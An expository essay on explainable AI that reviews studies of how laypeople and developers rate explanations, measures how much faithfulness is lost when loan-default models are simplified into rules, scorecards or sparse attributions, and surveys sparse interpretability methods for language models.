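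It is harder to decide whose goal should count. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that if the aim is to generate trust, persuading people that a decision was correct could matter more than telling them its true cause. By that standard, the most misleading explanation of the bail model was a success. Suresh and colleagues found persuasion among the goals in the literature but left it out of their framework because it was a goal of the companies deploying the systems, not of the people reading the explanations.

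## Do laypeople and developers want different explanations?

The common claim that laypeople put simplicity first and developers put faithfulness first can mean at least three things. Compared with developers, laypeople might want explanations that are easier to understand, want shorter ones, or mind less if an explanation is slightly false. A bank that believed the third version could send Dana a neat letter that misstates why it refused her, assuming she would prefer it to an accurate one. Surveys and interviews support the three versions to very different degrees.

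### The interviews behind the claim

Dhaini and colleagues state the claim about laypeople plainly in their discussion, but give no data or citation for it. Their interviews can't support it because no laypeople took part. They contacted 94 specialists in language processing and interviewed 15, ten from companies and five from universities. Asked what makes an explanation useful, the specialists mostly said that it should reflect what the model does and that it should be straightforward and easy to understand. They didn't have to rank these two qualities.

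If anything, the interviews are evidence against a sharp division between what laypeople and developers want, because the developers also asked for simplicity. Many wanted explanations to pass on to someone else. Their most common motive was to justify a model's outputs, for example to clients who were afraid to adopt a system that gave no reasons. Some said that explanations they understood were unclear to clients or project partners. This is second-hand evidence that laypeople find some explanations harder to understand than developers do, but it doesn't show that laypeople would accept a less faithful explanation to get an easier one.

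### Experts and end users on the same scale

Liao and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 end users to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale, separately for several contexts of use.

They found the experts by writing to 25 researchers, who passed the invitation on. Of the 35 who took part, 32 were researchers by job title and three were data scientists. All but two had experience developing models, but as a group they know more about explanation methods than a typical developer. Liao and colleagues recruited the end users on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and selected people who owned financial assets because this version of the survey was about an AI system for personal investing. The end users first did 12 short exercises to learn what the criteria meant.

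Both groups rated faithfulness highest (an average of 4.38 from the end users and 4.30 from the experts). The end users rated comprehensibility slightly higher than the experts did (4.05 against 3.89) but compactness lower (2.98 against 3.45), and compactness came last of their 12 criteria.

These averages aren't quite comparable, because only the experts rated model improvement, which includes debugging. The ratings for each context avoid this problem:

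| Context (experts / end users) | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | 4.61 / not asked | 3.94 / not asked | 3.42 / not asked |
| Capability assessment | 4.09 / 4.12 | 4.20 / 4.28 | 4.00 / 3.12 |
| Decision support | 4.14 / 4.31 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 3.31 / 2.84 |
| Adapting control | 4.26 / 4.38 | 3.63 / 3.81 | 3.31 / about 2.7 |
| Domain learning | 4.20 / 4.28 | 4.14 / 4.25 | 3.60 / 3.59 |
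| Auditing | 4.54 / 4.78 | 3.49 / 3.72 | 3.03 / 2.62 |

Without model improvement, the experts' average for faithfulness falls to 4.25, while their averages for comprehensibility and compactness stay the same. In all five shared contexts, the end users rated faithfulness and comprehensibility higher than the experts did, but they never rated compactness higher. They also rated completeness slightly higher overall (3.86 against 3.70). So the common claim is right about the direction of the difference if "simple" means easy to understand, but wrong if it means short.

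Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. Liao and colleagues found that the two groups weighted the 12 criteria differently overall (p = 0.002), but found no clear evidence that this difference varied between contexts (p = 0.529). The overall test doesn't identify which criteria were responsible. The groups' averages differ by only 0.08 for faithfulness and 0.16 for comprehensibility, by about half a point for compactness and for coherence (agreement with what the reader already knows), and by about 0.7 for personalisation, the largest gap. With only 67 people, the results are stronger evidence that the groups don't differ greatly over faithfulness than that they differ slightly.

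Experts and end users differed most over compactness for capability assessment, with a gap of nearly 0.9. Some experts seem to have answered on behalf of imagined users. One explained that omitting some details might help people new to the system, but the end users gave compactness much less weight. Experts may therefore believe more strongly than laypeople do that laypeople want short explanations.

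Liao and colleagues suggest that comprehensibility may be a better criterion than compactness, because examples, like the two past applications the bank might show Dana, can be more intuitive than a list of features even when they are no shorter.

### Finance staff and AI researchers

A difference in preference need not be about the amount of information. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, compared the preferences of 14 people who worked in finance or risk with those of 20 AI researchers. (Three of the finance group also did AI research.) They showed everyone a model that predicts loan default and another that detects fraud, each in four forms. One form was a formula that multiplies features raised to different powers, and the other three were simplifications of it. For the bank's model, with invented points, the simplifications might look like this:

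- Directional rule: predict a refusal when the last missed payment is recent, income is low and the number of recent credit applications is high.
- Scorecard: add 5 points for a missed payment in the last six months, 3 for an income under £30,000 and 2 for three or more recent credit applications. Refuse at 7 points or more.
- Tally: refuse if at least two of those three conditions hold.

Participants rated how easy each form was to understand and chose the one they would prefer to use in practice. Scorecards and tallies are counted together as point-based forms.

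| Preferred form | Finance and risk staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Formula | 14% | 10% |

Each person made one choice for each model, so 57 per cent is 16 of 28 choices and 18 per cent is about 7 of 40. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, but the two groups' preferences were close to opposite.

But both groups mostly rejected the formula, and the four forms of each model used the same features, so the groups did not disagree about whether to simplify. Difficulty reading scorecards does not seem to be why the finance staff avoided them, since for every form at least 92 per cent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Familiarity doesn't explain the result either, since the finance industry already uses scorecards.

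One possible explanation is that a directional rule reads like a reason a loan officer could give a customer. A scorecard is more like a program, because anyone can add up the points and get the decision. The directional rule looks simpler because it has no numbers, but it leaves "recent" undefined, so it's unclear which group chose the simpler form. The participants also chose without knowing how well each form predicted defaults or fraud, which varied considerably between forms.

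The study shows that a bank's engineers could choose a form of explanation for its loan officers that the officers wouldn't choose themselves. It can't show what someone in Dana's position would prefer, because the finance staff were professional users.

### Three robots with the same moves

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming, to isolate the effect of a background in AI. All were adults aged 25 or under, and the groups had similar levels of education.

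Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves but explained them differently. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language. Another only announced its move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the numbers that determined its choice, without labels. They ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in the robot, and their willingness to give it another chance after it failed.

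Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, and Ehsan and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how they ranked it. People without an AI background had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves, compared with the AI students. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that displayed numbers.

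The AI students also preferred reasons to bare announcements on all five measures, while the other group significantly preferred reasons only for friendliness. People in that group praised the announcements for being brief and direct. This is the best evidence in these studies that laypeople like short explanations more than developers do, although the announcements didn't explain anything. People valued them as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said it would.

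The AI students liked the numbers because they hoped to use them to diagnose faults. But most didn't know what the numbers meant, and the numbers couldn't show why one move was better than another. Some students trusted the numbers because they looked like the output of an algorithm. Some people in the other group also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

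The students' greater liking for numbers isn't evidence that they cared more about faithfulness, because Ehsan and colleagues hadn't told anyone that the numbers actually determined the robot's moves. People with and without AI training had to judge the explanations by appearance, and both groups preferred the most plausible ones. These were the reasons, which came from a separate language system designed to produce plausible rationales.

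### Laypeople differ among themselves

The largest of these studies, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), included no developers, but it shows how much laypeople's preferences vary. It analysed answers from 698 adults in the United States, who each read one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation.

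The complete style listed all the causes of the decision. One short style gave a counterfactual, another contrasted the person's case with their own past, and a third contrasted it with the case of someone who had received the opposite decision. The remaining two styles compared the person's case with that of someone who had received the same decision, one briefly and the other thoroughly.

Across all scenarios, people ranked the complete explanation first on every measure, including understandability. The brief comparison with someone who had received the same decision came last, and the counterfactual came second from last for both sufficiency and understandability. These rankings suggest that laypeople don't generally prefer the shortest explanation.

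In the refused-loan scenario, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant, and ranked the complete explanation lower than people in other scenarios did. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these styles suit decisions that a person either wins or loses. In two other scenarios, a short contrast did about as well as the complete explanation. One contrast compared patients who had a worrying diagnosis with a patient at lower risk, and the other compared the journey of drivers who were running late with their usual one.

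Dana's case resembles the refused loan, so she might well choose a short counterfactual. But the bank shouldn't infer from this that laypeople want short explanations in general, since she might prefer a complete list when she gets a diagnosis.

When people explained their rankings, their most common word of praise was "easy", with 126 mentions, compared with 66 for "clear" and 34 for "detailed". Many people evidently want explanations to be easy but not necessarily short. However, a list of all the causes in a written scenario is probably much shorter than a list of everything that affects a real model's output, so people who liked the complete style might not like 40 rows of contributions.

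In *“Good” XAI Design* (2025), 87 end users considered explanations in everyday scenarios and valued comprehensibility most. Contrasting a decision with an alternative, which researchers often recommend, may have had negative effects overall. The comprehensibility result fits the other evidence that laypeople care about ease, but the study had no comparison group of developers, so it can't show that laypeople care about ease more than developers do.

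### Professional roles

The division between laypeople and developers doesn't seem to explain most of the variation, because people who don't develop models also want different explanations from one another. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) found this in *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*. They interviewed two job seekers, two recruiters and two company representatives about a system that matches people with vacancies. Each person considered explanations presented as a text, a graph and a bar chart.

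The job seekers preferred a short text that would let them judge a vacancy quickly, with facts such as the salary and location at the top. The company representatives preferred a graph they could take in at a glance. The two recruiters also liked text, but they wanted access to a fuller version so that they had more to say when trying to persuade a candidate and an employer that they suited each other. One recruiter saw no need for brevity, while the other would have been satisfied with three paragraphs of three sentences.

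Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected people who knew about AI to prefer the graph. But a job seeker with considerable knowledge of AI preferred the text, and both company representatives preferred the graph, though neither had a strong AI background. The researchers think experience with graphs mattered more than knowledge of AI. Interviews with two people per role can't establish what recruiters or job seekers generally want, but they offer plausible reasons why preferences differ.

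Roles also overlap. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had experience in more than one role. A developer might also train users, for example, and an end user might write some software. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the kind of explanation people need depends only to a limited extent on their stakeholder group, because people in the same group can have different responsibilities.

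Only about half of the interviewees said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Some of the professionals would rather have had access to an engineer they trusted. Surveys that ask people to rate explanations don't measure whether people want them, because the surveys' designers assume that everyone does.

### A language model that plays the end user

Surveying several groups is slow, so some researchers now use a language model in place of human respondents. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from the point of view of four personas: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. They collected 17,252 sets of ratings, each covering eight criteria.

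The end-user persona generally gave the lowest ratings, and the developer and data scientist the highest. Persona accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in ratings of perceived simplicity, but only about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings of faithfulness. At first sight, this seems to strongly support the common claim.

However, the model's instructions already contained this claim. They described an end user with no technical background ("just want a clear, simple explanation") and a developer whose goal was to debug the system. The ratings therefore show that GPT-5.4 could follow a description of a stereotypical end user, but they do not show that real end users fit that description.

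The researchers also compared the model's ratings with those of 48 people and found a fairly strong correlation of 0.69. But these people answered as themselves, without roles, and the comparison averaged the model's ratings over all four personas, so it can't show whether the differences between personas match those between real developers and end users. The correlation also combined all eight criteria. For actionability alone, the model ranked the four explanations in the comparison almost in the opposite order to the people.

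Another problem with using the result to support the claim is that the model rated how intuitive each explanation was, not how important it is for explanations to be intuitive. Even if the ratings were accurate, they would show only that end users find existing explanations harder to follow, and someone who finds an explanation hard can still want it to be faithful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed to find out whether the outputs match what real stakeholders think.

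### Why readers want different things

Background knowledge is the most obvious reason for differences, and it affects which forms of explanation people find easy. The job seekers struggled with a graph until someone explained it, and other candidates' identification numbers meant nothing to them. An engineer with database access could have looked those numbers up.

People's knowledge of the subject affects which explanations they prefer, as does their knowledge of AI. In Ahn and colleagues' loan scenario, people often said that employment or income was obviously the critical factor, and preferred explanations that mentioned it. They made fewer such comments about medical diagnoses, which they knew less about. A short explanation can therefore satisfy people because it names the cause they already expected. If Dana assumes that banks care most about income, she may be satisfied with a letter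 that cites her income and leaves out her missed payment.

The explanation people want also depends on how much time they have. A loan officer with a customer waiting has less time than a customer choosing her data settings. A company may receive hundreds of applications for one vacancy, so its staff have good reason to want a graph they can scan. Developers can be short of time too, so time pressure doesn't distinguish them from laypeople.

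People who are responsible for an outcome often need more detail than people who only receive it. The recruiters wanted material for conversations with both sides, and some of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees had to explain an AI system to other people. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, the experts' average rating for completeness rose from 3.11 in decision support to 4.37 in auditing, and the end users' rose from 3.59 to 4.19. These ratings differed much more between tasks than between groups.

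Having to explain a decision to someone else can also be a reason to want a simpler explanation. A loan officer who has to tell Dana why she was refused a loan needs to know enough to answer her questions, but also needs a sentence she will understand. This may be why the specialists in Dhaini and colleagues' study asked for both faithfulness and simplicity.

Readers also differ in whether they can check an explanation. The recruiters said they would want to read the CV and vacancy before relying on a recommendation. The company representatives distrusted the phrase "relevant experience" because they couldn't judge from the explanation how relevant the experience was. In both cases, a shorter explanation would have been harder to verify unless it came with the original documents.

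Dana can confirm that she missed a payment four months ago, but not that it lowered her score by 0.12. The bank's engineer can test that by changing the date of the missed payment and running the model again. The engineer therefore has some chance of discovering that an explanation is false, while Dana has almost none. This gives laypeople a reason to care about faithfulness at least as much as developers do.

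It may also help explain why both groups in Liao and colleagues' survey wanted explanations to state their limits. Experts and end users both rated this 4.25 on average, higher than either group rated comprehensibility. Telling Dana that her letter covers only the three largest contributions would make it longer, but would warn her not to treat the other 37 features as irrelevant.

### The version of the claim that survives

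On this evidence, people without a technical background probably care slightly more than developers about whether an explanation is easy to understand, and are less attracted to unexplained numbers. But the difference in comprehensibility ratings is small, and developers want easy explanations too.

Laypeople don't generally want shorter explanations. The end users in Liao and colleagues' survey ranked compactness last, and the 698 people in Ahn and colleagues' study ranked the complete style first overall. Laypeople may want shorter explanations in particular situations, such as when they are refused a loan. People without an AI background also viewed the robot's brief announcements more favourably than the AI students did.

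None of these studies found that laypeople care less about faithfulness than developers do, and the one survey of both groups found nearly equal ratings. However, these ratings don't show what respondents would give up for faithfulness, because they could call every criterion "very important". People also can't usually tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, so they may say they value faithfulness and still choose a plausible but false explanation.

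A proper test would have laypeople and developers choose between a simpler explanation and a more faithful one, with the same task, time and responsibility for the result. For example, researchers could offer both groups a decision tree with two questions that agrees with a bank's model for 88 of every 100 applicants, or one with ten questions that agrees for 97, and tell them both figures. If laypeople chose the smaller tree more often than developers did, that would suggest they are more willing to give up faithfulness for simplicity.

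## How much faithfulness is lost when an explanation is simplified?

The scores for those two decision trees are made up. To offer people the same choice for a real model, someone has to measure how far each simplification departs from it, and preferably find the one that departs least.

### The price of complexity

Many explanation methods search for it by minimising a single sum:

unfaithfulness + λ × complexity

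CORELS minimises a similar sum, but with misclassified cases in place of unfaithfulness. The user sets λ, the penalty for each added part. When λ is zero, length carries no penalty and the explanation matches the model as closely as the method allows. As λ rises, the explanation gets shorter and less faithful.

For attributions, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the usual form of the sum as

(1/m) Σ φ(zᵢ) (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ψ(w)

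Here z₁ to zₘ are altered copies of the input, f(z) is the model's output and w·z is the output of the explanation's linear formula. The factor φ sets how much each copy counts, and ψ is the penalty on complexity. LIME and one version of SHAP follow this pattern and differ mainly in their choice of φ.

Dana's attribution illustrates the effect of increasing the penalty on complexity. This example ignores the 36 minor features and assumes that the method either reports each of the other four contributions at its true value or omits it. Unfaithfulness is the sum of the squares of the omitted contributions, and complexity is the number of features reported.

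| Price per feature (λ) | Features reported | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missed payment, income, credit applications, address | 0 |
| 0.001 | Missed payment, income, credit applications | 0.0009 |
| 0.002 | Missed payment, income | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | Missed payment | 0.0061 |
| 0.02 | None | 0.0205 |

The explanation becomes wrong between the third and fourth rows, because the missed payment alone would not have led to a refusal. The sum does not show where this happens. The penalty is also hard to choose, since few people could say what 0.002 means, while most could say whether they want two reasons or three. A sparsity budget instead fixes the number of features, and effective complexity fixes the error and minimizes the number of features.

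Finding the best set of features is slow when there are many to choose from, so methods often penalise the total size of the weights instead of their number. Tadesse and colleagues do this because it is easier to optimise. However, the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. With a penalty of 0.08 on total size, the best solution moves each of Dana's contributions 0.04 towards zero. Her credit applications and address drop out, the contribution of her missed payment shrinks from −0.12 to −0.08, and that of her income shrinks from −0.06 to −0.02, so the letter gives two reasons and understates both. LIME avoids this by using the penalty only to choose the features, then refitting their weights without it.

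### Choosing the trade-off deliberately

Tadesse and colleagues built a method that lets users choose how much importance to give each of several properties, including faithfulness, complexity and robustness (how little the explanation changes between inputs). These properties conflict unless the model is linear. One of their test functions adds up the cubes of its inputs, so the effect of a small change in an input x is 3x², which is 3 when x is 1 and 75 when x is 5. The most robust explanation gives the same weight everywhere, and the best single weight for inputs between −5 and 5 is the average, 25, which is much too high at 1 and much too low at 5. A user who wants something in between can give robustness more or less importance.

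Other methods have settings that are supposed to make such trades but don't always do so. SmoothGrad averages the effect of an input over many randomly shifted copies, and larger shifts are meant to trade some faithfulness for robustness. For the cubic function, shifts with a standard deviation of δ add 3δ² to every weight. This makes all the explanations less accurate without changing the differences between them, as the experiments also showed. For an exponential function, changing the setting sometimes made the explanations both less faithful and less robust.

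Some loss of faithfulness is avoidable, because another explanation would be just as simple or robust but closer to the model. In the tests that included complexity, the method that directly optimised these properties covered the whole range of best available trade-offs. But most of these tests used functions with only three inputs, so a simple explanation had little to leave out.

### From 42 features to a tally

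Lumadjeng and colleagues used real financial data to measure how much faithfulness is lost at each step of simplification. Their model was already an equation, so the full explanation was exact and any difference between a simplified explanation and the model came from the simplification.

The equation predicts loan default by multiplying 42 features, each raised to its own power. They fitted it to data on 395,492 loans, of which 10.1 per cent ended in default. All features run from 0.01 to 10.01 after rescaling, so the size of an exponent shows how strongly a feature affects the score, and its sign shows in which direction. Lumadjeng and colleagues then derived the four simpler forms that the finance staff and AI researchers compared:

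- The **pruned equation** keeps only the features with the largest exponents. They kept as few as they could while staying within 0.01 of the full equation's performance on separate data, which left about seven of the 42.
- The **directional rule** keeps those features but replaces every exponent with +1 or −1, so they all matter equally.
- The **scorecard** turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition, usually by splitting it at the median, and gives each condition between one and five points.
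- The **tally** counts how many of the conditions hold.

The scorecard and tally both come from the pruned equation, not the directional rule, so the scorecard includes a rough version of the exponents that the rule omits.

Pruning can change any one score by only a limited amount. Within the rescaled range, the logarithm of a feature is at most 4.6 from zero, so dropping a feature changes the logarithm of the score by at most 4.6 times that feature's exponent. If the dropped exponents add up to 0.1, the score can change by a factor of at most 1.6. This bound does not limit how many borrowers change places in the ranking.

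Their worked example is a small equation for credit-card default with three features: utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) with an exponent of 1.4, months employed with −0.9, and age with −0.4. Scaling the exponents so that the largest gets five points, then rounding, gives 5, 3 and 1. An applicant who isn't young but has high utilisation and a short employment history gets 5 + 3 = 8 points on the scorecard and 2 on the tally. Both methods flag this applicant, because the scorecard's threshold is 6 points and the tally's is 2. Only the tally flags a young applicant with a short employment history and low utilisation, who gets 4 points on the scorecard but still 2 on the tally.

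The directional rule can reverse the order of two applicants. Here are two invented ones, with their features on the rescaled range:

| | Utilisation | Months employed | Age | Score from equation | Score from directional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicant | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Younger applicant | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The equation ranks the older applicant as riskier because utilisation matters far more than age, but the rule treats the two as equally important and ranks the younger applicant as riskier.

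Lumadjeng and colleagues measured faithfulness with Kendall's tau, which is based on counting such reversals. It is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, corrected for ties. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated scores. They measured predictive performance separately, with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is high when a score ranks the real defaults above the other loans. A random ranking has a PR-AUC close to the share of defaults, which is 0.101 in the loan data.

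They also ran the whole procedure on a second dataset, Default, which has 30,000 cases and a default rate of 22.1 per cent. All results are averages over five random splits of the data.

| | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: PR-AUC | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Loan: rank agreement | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.568 | 0.206 | 0.196 |
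| Default: PR-AUC | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Default: rank agreement | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.375 | 0.530 |

Pruning 35 features from the loan model barely affected how well it predicted defaults, but it changed how the model ranked borrowers. The rank agreement of 0.846 means that the pruned and full equations put about 92 per cent of pairs in the same order. An explanation that omits those features is therefore less faithful than the predictive result suggests.

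The directional rule lost much more, apparently because it ignores the sizes of the exponents. In one fitted loan equation, total interest received has an exponent of 1.92 and outstanding principal has −0.12, a sixteenfold difference in size. The scorecard keeps a rough version of that difference, but it gives a borrower just above the median the same points as one at the extreme. Using cut-offs in this way lost more than ignoring the exponents did. The directional rule kept about 69 per cent of the full equation's advantage over a random ranking, while the scorecard kept 29 per cent and the tally 25 per cent. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cut-offs in advance to isolate this effect. A bank that tuned its cut-offs, or split each feature into several bands, would probably lose less.

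On the Default data, the directional rule predicted as well as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380) but ranked about 13 per cent of pairs in the opposite order. Someone who checked only how well the rule predicted would miss this loss of faithfulness. If the bank used the equation to make decisions and the rule to explain them, some customers would get reasons from a model that ranked them differently. The tally also did better than the scorecard on this data, even though it has less information. Perhaps exponents fitted to exact values are a poor guide to how many points a yes-or-no condition should get.

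Simplification can also make a minor feature decisive. In one equation from the same study, for detecting fraudulent online accounts, the customer's sex has an exponent of only 0.01 and can change the score by about 7 per cent, while the number of accounts sharing an internet address can change it almost 50-fold. The tally for this equation flags an account only when four conditions all hold. One condition is that the customer is of a particular sex, so the tally never flags customers of the other sex. An auditor who saw only the tally would report severe discrimination that the equation doesn't contain.

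One common check would not detect any of this, because it only tests whether the probabilities are right on average. Lumadjeng and colleagues converted each form's scores into probabilities and tested whether, for example, about a fifth of the loans with a 20 per cent estimate ended in default. Even the loan tally was off by only 0.002 on average, but a rule that gave every borrower a 10.1 per cent chance of default would also pass.

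### Forecasting the loss

A bank would rather know the cost of a simplification before making it. For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and colleagues derive a forecast from the fitted exponents and the training data. They first calculate the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two scores:

ρ = βᵀΣd / (√(βᵀΣβ) × √(dᵀΣd))

Here β is the list of exponents, d is the list of their signs, and Σ records how the logarithms of the features vary together. They then convert the correlation into a forecast of rank agreement:

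τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ)

If the features are independent and equally spread out, ρ is the sum of the exponents' absolute values, divided by the square root of the product of the number of features and the sum of the squared exponents. For the three-feature equation, ρ is 2.7 / √(3 × 2.93) = 0.91, so the forecast is 0.73. If the exponents were 1.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the forecast would be only 0.46, because the rule would give two negligible features the same importance as the dominant one.

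The forecast was accurate on three of the four datasets. Across 15 fitted equations, the average error was 0.017 and the largest was 0.039, although the actual agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.83. On the loan data, agreement varied widely between random splits of the same loans. A bank would therefore learn little about its own rule from the average of 0.568, and a forecast for its particular equation would be more useful.

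On the fraud data, the average error in forecasting rank agreement was 0.236. In one case, a correlation of 0.973 gave a forecast of 0.85, but the actual agreement was 0.44. The conversion from correlation (ρ) to rank agreement (τ) assumes that the logarithms of the features follow a smooth, roughly bell-shaped distribution. The important features in the fraud data are small whole numbers, such as how many accounts share a device, so many customers get tied scores. These ties affect rank agreement, which compares customers pair by pair, but hardly affect correlation. A lender whose model relies on counts, such as recent credit applications, should build the rule and measure the agreement directly.

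### When a longer explanation doesn't help

Koriche and colleagues found that allowing an explanation to use more features may or may not restore any faithfulness lost by shortening it, depending on whether the explanation matches the model at the point it is meant to explain.

LIME doesn't require its formula to reproduce the model's output for the real application. For Dana, a formula with three features might give a score of 0.63 when the model gave 0.54, and it would then explain an approval although she was refused. SHAP values add up to the difference between her score and the average of 0.74, but only if all of them are included. Adding just her three largest contributions to the average gives 0.52 instead of 0.54. Koriche and colleagues built explanations that stay within a sparsity limit and reproduce the model's output exactly for the case being explained, a condition they call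 anchoring.

They compared these with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, using ten cases from each and a limit of five non-zero weights. LIME's explanations stayed within the limit but did not match the model's output in any of the 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the difference was large enough that the explanation gave a different class from the model's.

On several datasets, LIME matched the model more closely on average across the altered copies. Its advantage was largest where its error on the real case was largest (a correlation of 0.92), which suggests that it improved its average fit by giving up accuracy on the real case, where the reader needs it.

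The comparison reverses under a measure called relevance error, which for a rule is one minus its precision. If the model approves 7 per cent of the similar applicants who share Dana's missed payment and low income, a letter citing only those two reasons has a relevance error of 0.07. LIME with five weights had a higher relevance error than the best anchored explanations on 15 datasets and tied with them on the remaining one. On a credit-approval dataset, LIME's error was 0.043 and that of the best anchored explanations was 0.007.

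Koriche and colleagues then varied the budget from one weight to eight on four of the datasets. The error of the anchored explanations fell steadily as the budget grew. LIME's error was higher at every budget, and on data about criminal defendants it didn't fall consistently. With eight weights, it was about four times the error of the anchored explanations. Even with 100,000 altered copies, LIME did worse than anchored explanations fitted to 100.

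The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because their framework is designed to improve relevance and LIME ran with its default settings. But a refused applicant would expect an explanation to match her own refusal, whatever the method's designers intended.

The experiments by Koriche and colleagues also give an estimate of how much faithfulness is lost by limiting the number of weights. For comparison, they fitted anchored explanations that could spread their weight over many features, and measured the average error over the altered copies on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. On credit-approval data with 17 yes-or-no features, limiting the explanation to five weights raised the error from 0.090 to 0.107. On cancer-drug data with 1,652 features, it raised the error sixfold, from 0.003 to 0.018. But the longer explanations for the cancer data used about 1,400 weights, which even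 a researcher would struggle to read.

### Simplifying the inside of a language model

Researchers who study how language models work face this problem on a much larger scale. For each piece of text, a model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A neuron, the unit that produces one of these numbers, often responds to several unrelated things, so even people who want every detail need a simpler description.

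A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations at one point in a model into a much longer list of patterns, nearly all of them inactive, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that are active. A pattern might be active only on text about medicine, for instance. Researchers call these patterns features, a word they also use for a model's inputs. Training either minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on active patterns, or minimises the error with a limit on how many patterns can be active. In both cases, the reconstruction error is the measure of unfaithfulness.

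Suppose the activations are 4, 3 and 1, with one pattern for each position. Rebuilding them from the strongest pattern alone gives 4, 0 and 0, which misses 10/26 of the total squared size, or 38 per cent. Adding the next strongest reduces that to 4 per cent, and using all three reduces it to zero. A real autoencoder may have millions of patterns to choose from, but there too, allowing fewer active patterns gives a researcher less to read and leaves more of the activations unexplained.

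A small reconstruction error can still change what the model does, because later layers may amplify the part that is missing. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with images that a classifier labelled correctly every time. When the rest of the classifier ran on activations that one existing method had rebuilt from a few concepts, it recognised only 40 per cent of the trains. The paper's own method also penalises changes to the classifier's predictions, and it kept accuracy at 100 per cent for every class tested.

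An explanation can match a model's predictions and still describe the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what later layers will compute. In a small artificial model with known workings, this tool could replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. If the bank's model combined a missed payment and several credit applications into a measure of financial strain and then refused strained applicants, such an explanation would link each feature directly to the refusal and leave out the measure of strain.

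Researchers may not always need an autoencoder to get a sparse description. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of layer give as sparse a description as autoencoders do. Using the neurons directly also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### Making the model itself sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models to have few connections, rather than describing an ordinary model in fewer parts. Rudin recommends a similar approach for loan and bail decisions. After each training step, the OpenAI team set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

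The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the model was frozen at its average value. A circuit is a set of neurons and other units, together with the connections between them. Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

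One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

The circuit for closing nested lists provides better evidence that these explanations are faithful, because it led to a testable prediction. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

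Simplifying these explanations reduced the model's ability, whereas shortening an attribution makes it describe the model less accurately. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

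*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains why they accepted this drawback. A sparse autoencoder limits how many patterns are active at once, but those patterns can still affect one another in many small ways. Setting most weights to zero limits these interactions.

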